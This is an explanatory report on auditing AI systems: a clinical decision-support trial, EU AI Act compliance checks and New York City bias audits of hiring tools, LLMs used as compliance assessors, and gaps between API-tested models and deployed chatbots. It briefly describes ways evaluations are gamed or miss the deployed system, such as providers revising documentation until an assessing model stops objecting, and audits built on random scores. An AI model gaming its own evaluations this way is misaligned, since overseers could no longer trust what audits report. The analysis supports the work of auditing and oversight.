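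In the trial, clinicians received no extra incentive to use the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. But the experts too were working from records, so some clinicians may have had good reasons that they didn't write down.

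Following more advice would help only if the advice were good or clinicians could tell when it wasn't. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians still had to request the tool's comments. The clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits. The tool gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted it at least partly in 67 of those. In Nigeria, workers followed 37% of the suggestions that brought their plans closer to the physician's and 34% of those that took them further away. The workers were therefore hardly filtering the advice, provided that the physician's plan is the right comparison and GPT-5 classified the suggestions correctly.

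All three explanations are probably partly right. AI Consult probably improves some decisions, the ratings of records overstate the improvement, and few of the improved decisions affect whether a patient is well two weeks later. Evidence about other tools is consistent with this. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) reviewed ten studies of AI tools, mostly risk predictors and image classifiers. Several tools improved detection or some part of care, but neither of the two trials that measured outcomes important to patients found a benefit.

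To find out whether care improves along with the notes, researchers could record a sample of consultations and compare what clinicians said and did with what they wrote. They could also send actors trained to present a fixed set of symptoms to clinicians with and without the tool. If clinicians in both groups asked the same questions and prescribed the same drugs but wrote different notes, the ratings would mostly reflect the writing.

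A larger trial could test whether the outcome measure is too coarse, but a trial that measured a more common outcome would cost less. If 20% of patients had a bad result instead of 2%, the formula gives about 10,600 patients to detect a 13% reduction, rather than 128,000. Researchers could, for example, enrol people with high blood pressure and measure it again after six months. This would also help settle the disagreement in Nigeria, because it would show whether the extra attention to hypertension helps patients. The result would apply only to hypertension, so researchers would need to repeat the trial for other conditions, such as malnutrition in children.

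To measure how much clinicians' responses matter, a trial needs three groups: no tool, the tool alone, and the tool with Penda's coaching. Simply comparing clinicians who follow the advice with those who don't would be misleading, because those who follow it may be more careful in other ways. If patients did better only in the group with coaching, a clinic that bought the software without the coaching could not expect the same result. If coached clinicians followed far more of the advice and their patients still did no better, even on a sensitive measure, the problem would more likely be the advice than clinicians' failure to follow it.

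## Compliance audits under the EU AI Act

In a compliance audit, the examiner checks whether an application complies with a rule, whereas the medical studies compared applications with doctors or with patients' later outcomes. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

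Suppose a company builds a recruitment assistant on another firm's foundation model. The assistant reads CVs, scores each applicant against the job description and gives recruiters a shortlist. Under the Act, the company that builds and sells the assistant is the provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer. Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider.

### What applies in December 2026

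Providers do not have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Most of the Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers must also take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. If the assistant chats with applicants, the provider already has to make sure the applicants know they are dealing with an AI system.

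Some assistants may never have to meet the high-risk requirements. If a provider lawfully puts an assistant on the market before December 2027, the requirements apply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer that buys an assistant in 2028 should ask when the product first went on sale, as well as whether it complies.

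One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A harmonised standard is a specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the duties it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Providers may comply in another way, but they then have to show that they meet those duties.

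According to the European Commission, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline. Nannini, Smith and colleagues report in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that by early 2026 only the draft on quality management had been through public enquiry. The drafts on risk management, bias, and accuracy and robustness were still working documents, and the standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of the year. In July, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) still described the standards as forthcoming.

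National authorities designate outside organisations, called notified bodies, to assess certain high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation also cites delays in setting up these national arrangements and is meant to speed up the process. An organisation that wants to assess AI under both the Act and a product-safety law can now make a single application. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may, under certain conditions, also assess the AI in them, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

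### From a legal duty to a check

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". An auditor can't test that requirement directly and has to break it into parts.

Under Article 9, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must test the system before putting it on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Under Article 15, the instructions for use must state the accuracy metrics and the levels achieved. Under Annex IV, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, the technical documentation must explain why the metrics are appropriate and give the expected accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

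For the recruitment assistant, the evidence would include a dated test plan, a description of the test applications, the results and the instructions for use. The test might use 1,000 past applications that experienced recruiters have rated, 200 of them from qualified people. The provider would run the assistant on all 1,000 and count how many of the 200 reach the shortlist.

The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold. One sensible reading is a minimum rate and a required confidence level. Suppose the provider decides in advance that the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 80%. If the assistant shortlists 170 of the 200 qualified applicants, its rate is 85%, with an interval of about 80.1% to 89.9%, and the assistant passes. If it had shortlisted 34 of only 40 qualified applicants, the rate would still be 85%, but the lower limit would be about 74% and the assistant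 would fail.

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) broke down seven articles of the Act and the annex on documentation in this way. They worked with developers and compliance staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to produce a checklist of 94 items with 488 guiding questions, for example on how the provider chose its evaluation metrics and whether the test data represent the real context of use. The paper suggests evidence for each sample question about scoring, such as the prompts sent to the model or a report on how scores change when parts of a CV are removed.

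The compliance team is supposed to show that the provider satisfies every item, but none of the sample questions gives a minimum score. The table below shows how an auditor might turn each duty into a pass criterion. The tests are illustrations, since the Act does not prescribe them.

| Duty | Evidence | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9: test against metrics set in advance | Dated test plan and results | Run applications that recruiters have already rated | The provider's threshold |
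| Article 12: keep records | Logs of CVs, scores and software versions | Pick 20 old scores and trace how the assistant produced each one | All 20 traced |
| Article 14: allow human oversight | Description of what recruiters see and how they can override a score | Plant wrong scores and count how many recruiters correct | The provider's threshold |
| Article 15: declare accuracy | Instructions for use | Compare the declared figures with the test report | The figures and metrics match |

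Two auditors would probably agree on the results of the checks on records, but the checks on how well the assistant and the recruiters perform depend on a number that the provider has to choose.

### Who carries out the assessment

Before selling the assistant, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the Act's procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements. For every use in Annex III except biometrics, Article 43 requires internal control, an assessment the provider carries out without an outside body (European Commission's consolidated text). The provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation (Annex VI, Mishcon de Reya's copy).

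This is not an audit by Mökander and colleagues' definition, which requires independence. A provider can still hire an outside auditor, and an employer can require one before buying. Without one, the first outsider to examine the file may be a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act after products go on sale. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk requirements as €15 million.

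An outside assessment also starts with documents. Under Annex VII, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can require further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own where appropriate. It can therefore obtain evidence of how the system behaves that the documents alone would not provide. An employer that wanted such tests of recruitment software would have to arrange them by contract.

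### Choices that the accuracy duty leaves open

In its request to the standards bodies, the Commission explains that "accuracy" here means how well a system performs its task, not the statistical measure of that name. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices this leaves to the provider: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and what level is acceptable. They give the example of an app that detects melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population.

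Two hypothetical providers, Alder and Birch, each test a recruitment assistant on the same 1,000 applications, 200 of them from qualified people. Alder wants to save recruiters time, so it measures the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified. Birch wants to avoid excluding good candidates, so it measures the share of qualified applicants who reach the shortlist. Both set a threshold of 85% in advance and declare a result of 92%.

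| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants shortlisted | 100 | 300 |
| Qualified applicants shortlisted | 92 | 184 |
| Unqualified applicants shortlisted | 8 | 116 |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 108 | 16 |
| Declared result | 92% (92 of 100) | 92% (184 of 200) |
| Share of all decisions that were correct | 88.4% | 86.8% |

If an employer's applicants resemble those in the test, Alder's assistant will reject more than half of the qualified ones, while Birch's will reject 8%. Recruiters using Birch's assistant will have three times as many applications to read as those using Alder's. Ordinary accuracy, in the last row, does not show this difference and is slightly higher for Alder.

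Both providers could plausibly comply. Each set a metric and a threshold in advance, tested before release, gave a reason for its choice and declared the result. An authority might still object to Alder's file, because Article 9 also requires the provider to deal with foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and unfair exclusion from jobs is an obvious one. Alder could answer that the recruiters would otherwise have skimmed most of the applications. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, official guidance or court decision that defines an appropriate level of accuracy.

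The choice of test data can matter as much. Suppose 30% of an employer's qualified applicants have foreign qualifications or unusual CV formats, which were absent from Birch's test, and the assistant shortlists only 60% of them. If it still finds 92% of the others, its overall rate is

0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 60% = 82.4%

That is below Birch's own threshold, although Birch reported its test honestly. The Act requires test data to be representative for the intended purpose, which the provider defines. If Birch's instructions limit the assistant to standard domestic CVs, its test data may be adequate, and the employer is using the product outside its instructions. Article 9 would still require Birch to consider this use if it is reasonably foreseeable misuse.

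Providers also have to weigh one metric against another. Suppose Birch's assistant finds 95% of qualified men and 89% of qualified women at one setting, and 91% and 90% at another. The second setting reduces the gap from six points to one but, if half of the qualified applicants are women, lowers the overall rate from 92% to 90.5%. Both settings clear the threshold. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and under internal control the provider makes that judgment. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, prescribes which ratio an auditor must calculate.

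Standards may not narrow these choices much. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to cover how to select, measure and document metrics but not to set an acceptable error rate, partly because the uses are so varied. Recital 74, in the European Commission's consolidated text, ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". That would help an authority reject an assistant far worse than its competitors, but it would not settle the choice between Alder and Birch, whose products are good at different things.

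An auditor can make the two comparable without deciding what is appropriate by reporting how many qualified and unqualified applicants were shortlisted and how many of each were rejected. Employers could then calculate either metric and decide which errors they would rather have.

### Evidence from documents and evidence from behaviour

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) maps the Act's requirements to two complementary kinds of verification activity. Controls concern governance, documentation and safeguards, while tests provide empirical evidence of behaviour. A file can show that the provider wrote a test plan before the test, for example, but only the test results show how often the assistant was right.

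The mapping leans towards procedural checks, even for requirements that concern behaviour. All seven activities for human oversight are controls, including one to confirm that a person can take over from the system at any time. A recruitment assistant could pass this check with an override button that recruiters never use. Health workers in the Nigerian study were free to ignore the model's suggestions, but confirming this would not have revealed that they followed the harmful ones almost as often as the helpful ones.

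Five of the seven robustness activities are tests, but several are worded so that the auditor need only check whether somebody has tested. For example, the auditor is to "examine whether adversarial testing is conducted", which a report from the provider could satisfy even if the attacks succeeded. The only activity listed under accuracy and uncertainty is to review whether the model's confidence scores match its performance. In the Alder and Birch example, where 20% of applicants are qualified, an assistant that gave every applicant a 20% chance of being qualified would pass this check but be useless for drawing up a shortlist.

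*Article 15*, a guide from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, divides compliance checks into two groups. Some have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether there is evidence of cybersecurity tests and whether an alert goes out when performance drops. Others need judgment in context, such as whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use and whether the system performs reliably in real conditions. Auditors will find the yes-or-no checks easier to complete and defend, but an employer choosing an assistant probably cares more about the checks that need judgment.

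Companies that build on another company's model have difficulty getting some of the documentary evidence. Punzi and colleagues explain that the model's developer must, on request, give regulators a detailed account of how it trained the model, but owes the companies that build on it only a higher-level summary. The provider of the assistant is still responsible for conformity. The Act calls for a written agreement under which the supplier gives the provider the information and technical access it needs, and the 2026 regulation added a fine for failing in this duty. Punzi and colleagues point out that model developers usually have much more bargaining power than the companies that buy from them.

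Secrecy is less of an obstacle to gathering behavioural evidence. The provider can submit the same CV under a man's and a woman's name and compare the scores without knowing anything about the training data. If the scores differ, missing information about the model may make the cause harder to find, but the provider can still report the difference, adjust the assistant or withdraw it.

### Language models as compliance assessors

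*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that reading the technical documentation for one system takes up to two and a half days and costs up to €7,500, which helps to explain the interest in giving the job to language models. The benchmark tests how closely the models' verdicts match those of legal experts.

Because companies rarely publish such documentation, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional systems. The excerpts cover eight uses, including hiring, and each concerns the Act's article on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, or accuracy and robustness. For each excerpt, the model first wrote a profile specifying whether and how the system should breach the article. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

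Six people with legal training then labelled the excerpts. Three of them read each excerpt and rated the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also rated how realistic the excerpts were, and the median score was 4 out of 5.

The experts often disagreed. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.65 out of 1. One credit-scoring system, for example, received scores of 1, 5 and 5 for risk management. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict expert and one unusually lenient one. Agreement rose to 0.79 without them, though a provider can't choose how strict its assessor is.

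Ten models released in 2024 and 2025 read the same excerpts, and the researchers compared their ratings with the median of the three experts:

| Model | Agreement with the median (1 = perfect) | Average error, in points | Average bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.45 | −0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.77 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.56 | +0.46 |
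| o3 mini | 0.62 | 0.78 | +0.74 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. This is close agreement, although one point can separate a doubtful system from a probably compliant one. o3 mini was much too lenient, rating 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh and critical reduced its leniency but made its ratings worse on the other measures.

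These figures don't show that the best models assess compliance as well as an expert. The median of three ratings varies less than a single rating, so a model may match the median more closely than a fourth expert would. The experts could also consult outside sources, while the models had only the text they were given. Newer models would probably score higher, but the experts' disagreement with one another limits what a higher score could show.

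A more important limit for auditors is that the excerpts usually contain the evidence of the breach, because Marino and colleagues instructed the writing model to describe a system that breaches the article. A real provider might leave that evidence out, or not know about it. If Birch had never tested foreign CVs, its documentation would contain no figure for them, and a reader might notice the gap but could not learn the 60% figure. AIReg-Bench measures how well a model judges what a provider has written, and it contains no running systems to check the description against.

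Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a favourable verdict. A provider with access to the assessing model could revise its file until the objections stopped, much as Penda's clinicians revised their notes until AI Consult stopped flagging problems. The assessing model is therefore more useful for finding omissions in a draft than for deciding whether a system conforms. It could list every claim that lacks a supporting test result, and an auditor could then request those tests.

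### The case for procedural requirements

Even when they don't measure performance, procedural requirements can make the measurements more trustworthy. Suppose an assistant's true performance is exactly at the threshold on each of five unrelated metrics, so that it has a 50% chance of passing on any one of them. A provider that chose its metric after seeing the results would find at least one pass with a probability of

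1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

Real metrics overlap, so the advantage of choosing one after seeing the results would be smaller. A dated test plan removes that advantage, but a provider can still choose an easy metric in advance.

Records also make correction possible. If an employer discovers that the assistant has been giving low scores to people who took time off to raise children, the provider can use logs of the applications, scores and software versions to find out when the problem began, score the affected applicants again and tell other employers. A provider that has kept only a good test result may be unable to identify the people who were wrongly rejected. Records also matter for failures too rare to show up in a test the provider can afford to run.

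When an audit produces a bad score, an employer, a software company and a model developer could each blame the others. The Act makes the provider answerable for the finished system, so a regulator knows whom to order to fix it. Nannini and colleagues argue that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace.

A provider can follow all of these procedures well and still sell a poor product. Alder could keep perfect logs, name a responsible manager and document every decision, and its assistant would still reject 108 of 200 qualified applicants. Conformity should therefore not be treated as evidence of performance, but the procedures are still worth keeping because without them the rejections might go unnoticed.

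The Act allows providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before release, subject to safeguards, and requires them to monitor the systems afterwards. The 2026 regulation dropped the plan for a mandatory monitoring template and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by September 2027. Providers therefore also largely decide what to monitor.

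Interviews would not reveal a recruitment assistant's most serious errors, which are rejections of qualified applicants, because employers normally interview only the people it shortlists and learn nothing more about the rest. To estimate how many qualified people the assistant rejects, recruiters would have to read a random sample of the rejected applications without seeing the scores. In a sample of 100, they would expect to find about 12 qualified applicants with Alder's assistant and about 2 with Birch's.

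## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

New York City prescribes one calculation for hiring tools, whereas the EU's rules let a recruitment provider choose its own accuracy metric. Local Law 144, which dates from 2021 and has been enforced since July 2023, requires an independent auditor to do the calculation and the employer to publish the result.

### What the city requires

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the detailed rules for software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend job applicants or employees being considered for promotion. The law covers such a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

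Suppose two employers buy the same recruitment assistant to help choose whom to interview. The first gives the assistant's score 40% of the weight, and a recruiter's rating and a skills test 30% each. The law covers this use. The second gives the recruiter's rating 40%, and the assistant's score and the skills test 30% each, which the law does not cover unless the score overrules the other criteria.

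An employer may use a covered tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The city does not approve auditors, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Auditors normally work from records of the tool's past use, but may use test data if there are too few records.

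The employer must post a summary of the audit on its careers page, including the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results for each group and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, but it doesn't have to offer them another way to apply.

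### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selected and then divides:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in another. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. The auditor calculates these ratios separately for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

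The law sets no passing threshold and requires no action after a bad result, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has complied as fully as one that publishes 1.00. The 0.8 figure comes from the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline under which agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. It is a rule of thumb, so a ratio of 0.75 is a reason to investigate, not proof of illegal discrimination. Other discrimination laws still apply to the employer, whatever the audit found.

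The 0.75 ratio could also be due to chance, because the difference between the two selection rates is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11. The city does not require auditors to report this uncertainty, which matters most for small groups. In one of the city's worked examples, 3 of 12 Asian women scored above the median, which gave them a ratio of 0.33. Even if each woman had a 50% chance of scoring above the median, a result that low would occur about 7% of the time, and the example contains 14 such groups.

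For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) object that employers set their own cut-offs rather than use the median. Suppose 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 40 applicants, and 30 of them are men, then 15% of the men and 5% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.33.

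### A tool that selects at random

Suppose a tool ignores the applications and draws 110 of the same 300 people by lot. Everyone has the same chance, so the ratio of expected selection rates is 1. In any single draw, the ratio will usually be somewhat lower because the formula divides by the higher group's rate. It would fall below 0.8 in about one draw in six. With a hundred times as many applicants, that would almost never happen, and a large employer's audit would show a ratio close to 1 for the lottery.

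The lottery is still useless for finding good candidates. The assistant from Birch, a hypothetical provider, shortlisted 300 of 1,000 applicants, including 184 of the 200 who were qualified. A random draw of 300 would include about 60 of the qualified applicants. An employer that compared only the two bias audits would have no reason to prefer Birch's assistant.

A tool that makes no mistakes can also have a low impact ratio. If a job requires a nursing licence, and 40% of one group's applicants and 30% of another's hold one, selecting exactly the licensed applicants gives a ratio of 0.75. The federal Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, tell employers how to show that a selection procedure with an adverse impact is still job-related, as the National Law Review explains. A Local Law 144 audit doesn't have to address whether the procedure is job-related. The impact ratio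 can reveal a disparity, but it has almost no construct validity as a measure of how well a tool selects people.

### Testing validity and fairness together

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested both properties in language models that compare résumés. They collected 186 job descriptions and used language models to list the required and preferred qualifications for each job. The models then wrote a fictional résumé that met exactly the requirements. They made stronger candidates by adding one, two or three of the preferred qualifications, and weaker ones by removing the same number of required qualifications.

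A sound screener should pick the better candidate from each unequal pair. The researchers also made pairs with the same qualifications but different signals of race and sex, such as a name or an award from a professional association for a particular group. A sound screener should decline to choose between these candidates. Nine models, all released in 2025 or earlier, judged the pairs. The table shows five of them and gives a range where results differed between résumés written by Claude and those written by Gemini. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

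| Screener | Picked the better candidate, one qualification apart | Picked the better candidate, three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Choosing at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |

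Llama 3.3 70B looks no better than chance on the closest pairs, but in 94% of its errors across all the unequal pairs, it declined to choose. Llama 3.1 8B picked the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors. If recruiters review every undecided pair, most of Llama 3.3 70B's errors would add to their work, while most of Llama 3.1 8B's would lead to the better candidate being passed over.

When one candidate was better qualified, the models' errors favoured each group about equally. Disparities appeared when the candidates were equally qualified. With explicit signals such as awards, the models chose White men over an equally qualified candidate in 14% of cases, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. When the models had to choose, White men again had the lowest selection rates, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference. A tool's impact ratio may therefore depend partly on how often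 an employer's applicants are closely matched.

The correct answers are hard to dispute because the better candidate has all the other's qualifications and more. But real applicants rarely differ so clearly, and the tests did not measure job performance. With real, anonymised résumés from Reddit, the models picked the better candidate about nine percentage points less often on average. The tests also used general-purpose models rather than commercial hiring products, and newer models would probably do better.

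The method's main advantage is that an employer can run it on its own vacancies without hiring records. Castleman and colleagues present it as a way to measure validity and fairness as laws like Local Law 144 require, but that law requires only the fairness calculation.

### Why a missing report proves little

Soon after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of a tool. Only 11 employers had published both.

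Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report. This does not give a compliance rate, because an employer without a report may be breaking the law, may not use an automated hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's scope. It may also have posted a report that the students did not find. The researchers call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether a missing report is a violation. The share of covered employers that had posted a report would be 7% if 200 of the 267 used covered tools, but 70% if only 20 did.

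Asking the employers helped only a little, because 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them, and the researchers had no power to check. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city. A report can therefore be missing because the law led an employer to avoid the tools.

Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. A low ratio doesn't breach Local Law 144, but an applicant could use it in a discrimination claim. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said many tools on the market violated the four-fifths rule and some clients didn't publish audits they had paid for. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search. These findings are consistent with selective publication but don't prove it.

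### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53% of them included at least one ratio below 0.8. This sounds much worse than 9 in 386, but the units are different. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one:

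1 − (1 − 0.023)³⁰ ≈ 50%

Missing information makes the ratios harder to trust. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the city does not allow auditors to infer it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of *a* known applicants in a group, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

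Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. In the example with 30 of 100 selected, 50 unknown applicants would put the group's selection rate between 20% and 53%. The other group's rate is 40%, so the ratio could be as low as 0.5. At the upper limit, the disparity would be reversed, and the other group's ratio would be 0.75.

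Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios for which the calculation was possible might really be below 0.8. The figure was 28% under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones. Auditors could narrow the range by also reporting how often the tool selected the unknown applicants.

An audit that uses test data may not measure the hiring tool at all. About 16% of the audit reports used such data, and in some of these audits the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to produce impact ratios near 1 in large groups, even if the tool itself is badly biased. Auditors also applied the prescribed formula inconsistently. It should never produce a ratio above 1, yet 54% of audits contained one, generally because auditors disagreed about which group to use as the comparison.

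### Enforcement and later changes

The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and say enforcement depends on complaints. Applicants are poorly placed to complain because they seldom know whether an employer used a tool or how much weight the employer gave the score.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one. The state's count is uncertain because its reviewers also had to judge whether the law covered each tool. Still, the difference suggests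 that the city was missing problems that another reviewer could see.

Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* reported that the enforcing agency had gained money, staff and a research division, and was focusing on algorithmic decisions, among other subjects. These changes show that the agency has more capacity to enforce the law, but not yet that compliance has improved. The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

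Federal changes could affect how people read the audits. The city takes its race and sex categories from a form that employers file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which proposed abolishing the form in July 2026 (EEOC, 2026). If the form is abolished, the city may have to write its own list. The commission also planned to rescind parts of the Uniform Guidelines, with final action projected for November. That could weaken the four-fifths rule as a benchmark, but the city's law would still have no passing threshold.

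### Judging the law as a disclosure law

Defenders of the law can reply that it was never meant to certify good tools. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as requiring employers to "transparently account for how their systems behave" toward job seekers. On this view, a lottery's ability to do well in a bias audit is not a flaw, because the audit measures only whether the tool selected some groups less often than others. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) gives the law a larger purpose, combating discrimination in hiring. The two aims are compatible if disclosure leads applicants to avoid unfair tools and employers to buy fairer ones.

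The defence is right about the random tool, but the law has given applicants little information. Even with training, the students often failed to find a report in half an hour, and none of the reports they found had enough detail to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant who learned that a tool's ratio was 0.75 would have nothing to compare it with, because no law requires employers to publish the same figure for their human recruiters.

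Disclosure has been more useful to researchers. Without the law, Gerchick and colleagues could not have compared 116 audits or discovered that some were based on random numbers. But the published audits can't show how common disparities are across the city's employers, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tool, and employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them.

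Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place. This would make reports easier to find but would not settle which tools the law covers. The city could also require every employer that uses software to screen applicants to register either an audit or a reason the law does not cover its tool. An inspector could then check that reason against how much weight recruiters give the tool's score.

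## Whether the audited system is the one people use

In some of New York's bias audits, the auditor used random numbers instead of the hiring tool's scores. Most auditors test real software, but they often access it differently from the public, or test a version that the company later changes. In either case, the result may not apply to the product in use, even if the test cases and grading are sound.

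### What separates a model from a product

Software developers send requests to a foundation model through an application programming interface, or API. An auditor can use the API to put thousands of questions to a model overnight, whereas testing a chat website often means copying answers by hand. For this reason, according to *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), most evaluations of AI health advice use the API. The chat website is a different system, even when it runs the same model. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, map the parts that can come between a model and its users, including these:

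| Part | What it does | How a test may differ from use |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Set rules for the model before the user types anything | The API may omit the website's instructions |
| Retrieval | Finds web pages or documents for the model to draw on | The test may draw on other sources |
| Tools | Let the model look up or change records | The test may use imitation tools and made-up records |
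| Filters | Block or replace certain requests and answers | The company may apply them only on its own website |
| Memory | Adds details from the user's earlier conversations | The test usually starts with no history |
| Settings | Fix such things as the model version and the randomness of its wording | The auditor may choose other settings |

Retrieval alone can make the audited system very different from the one people use. The Decoder describes a study by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues of the news sources ChatGPT cites. Two German sites owned by Axel Springer, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, made up about 13% of references on the web version and 2% through the API. An auditor who used the API to check ChatGPT's sources for political balance would have examined a different set of sources from the one web users saw.

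An auditor also cannot apply a standard correction to API results, because the gap between API and web answers runs in different directions for different models. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), researchers had chatbots score a pseudo-scientific claim. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast consistently gave it 75 through the API, but on the web it gave 0 in thirteen of fifteen runs and 40 and 42 in the other two. Gemini 3 Pro scored it lower through the API, averaging 15, than on the web, where it averaged about 36. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) finds the same problem with benchmark scores. It also cites evidence that the same prompt can get different answers from an API call with no history and from a real user's session.

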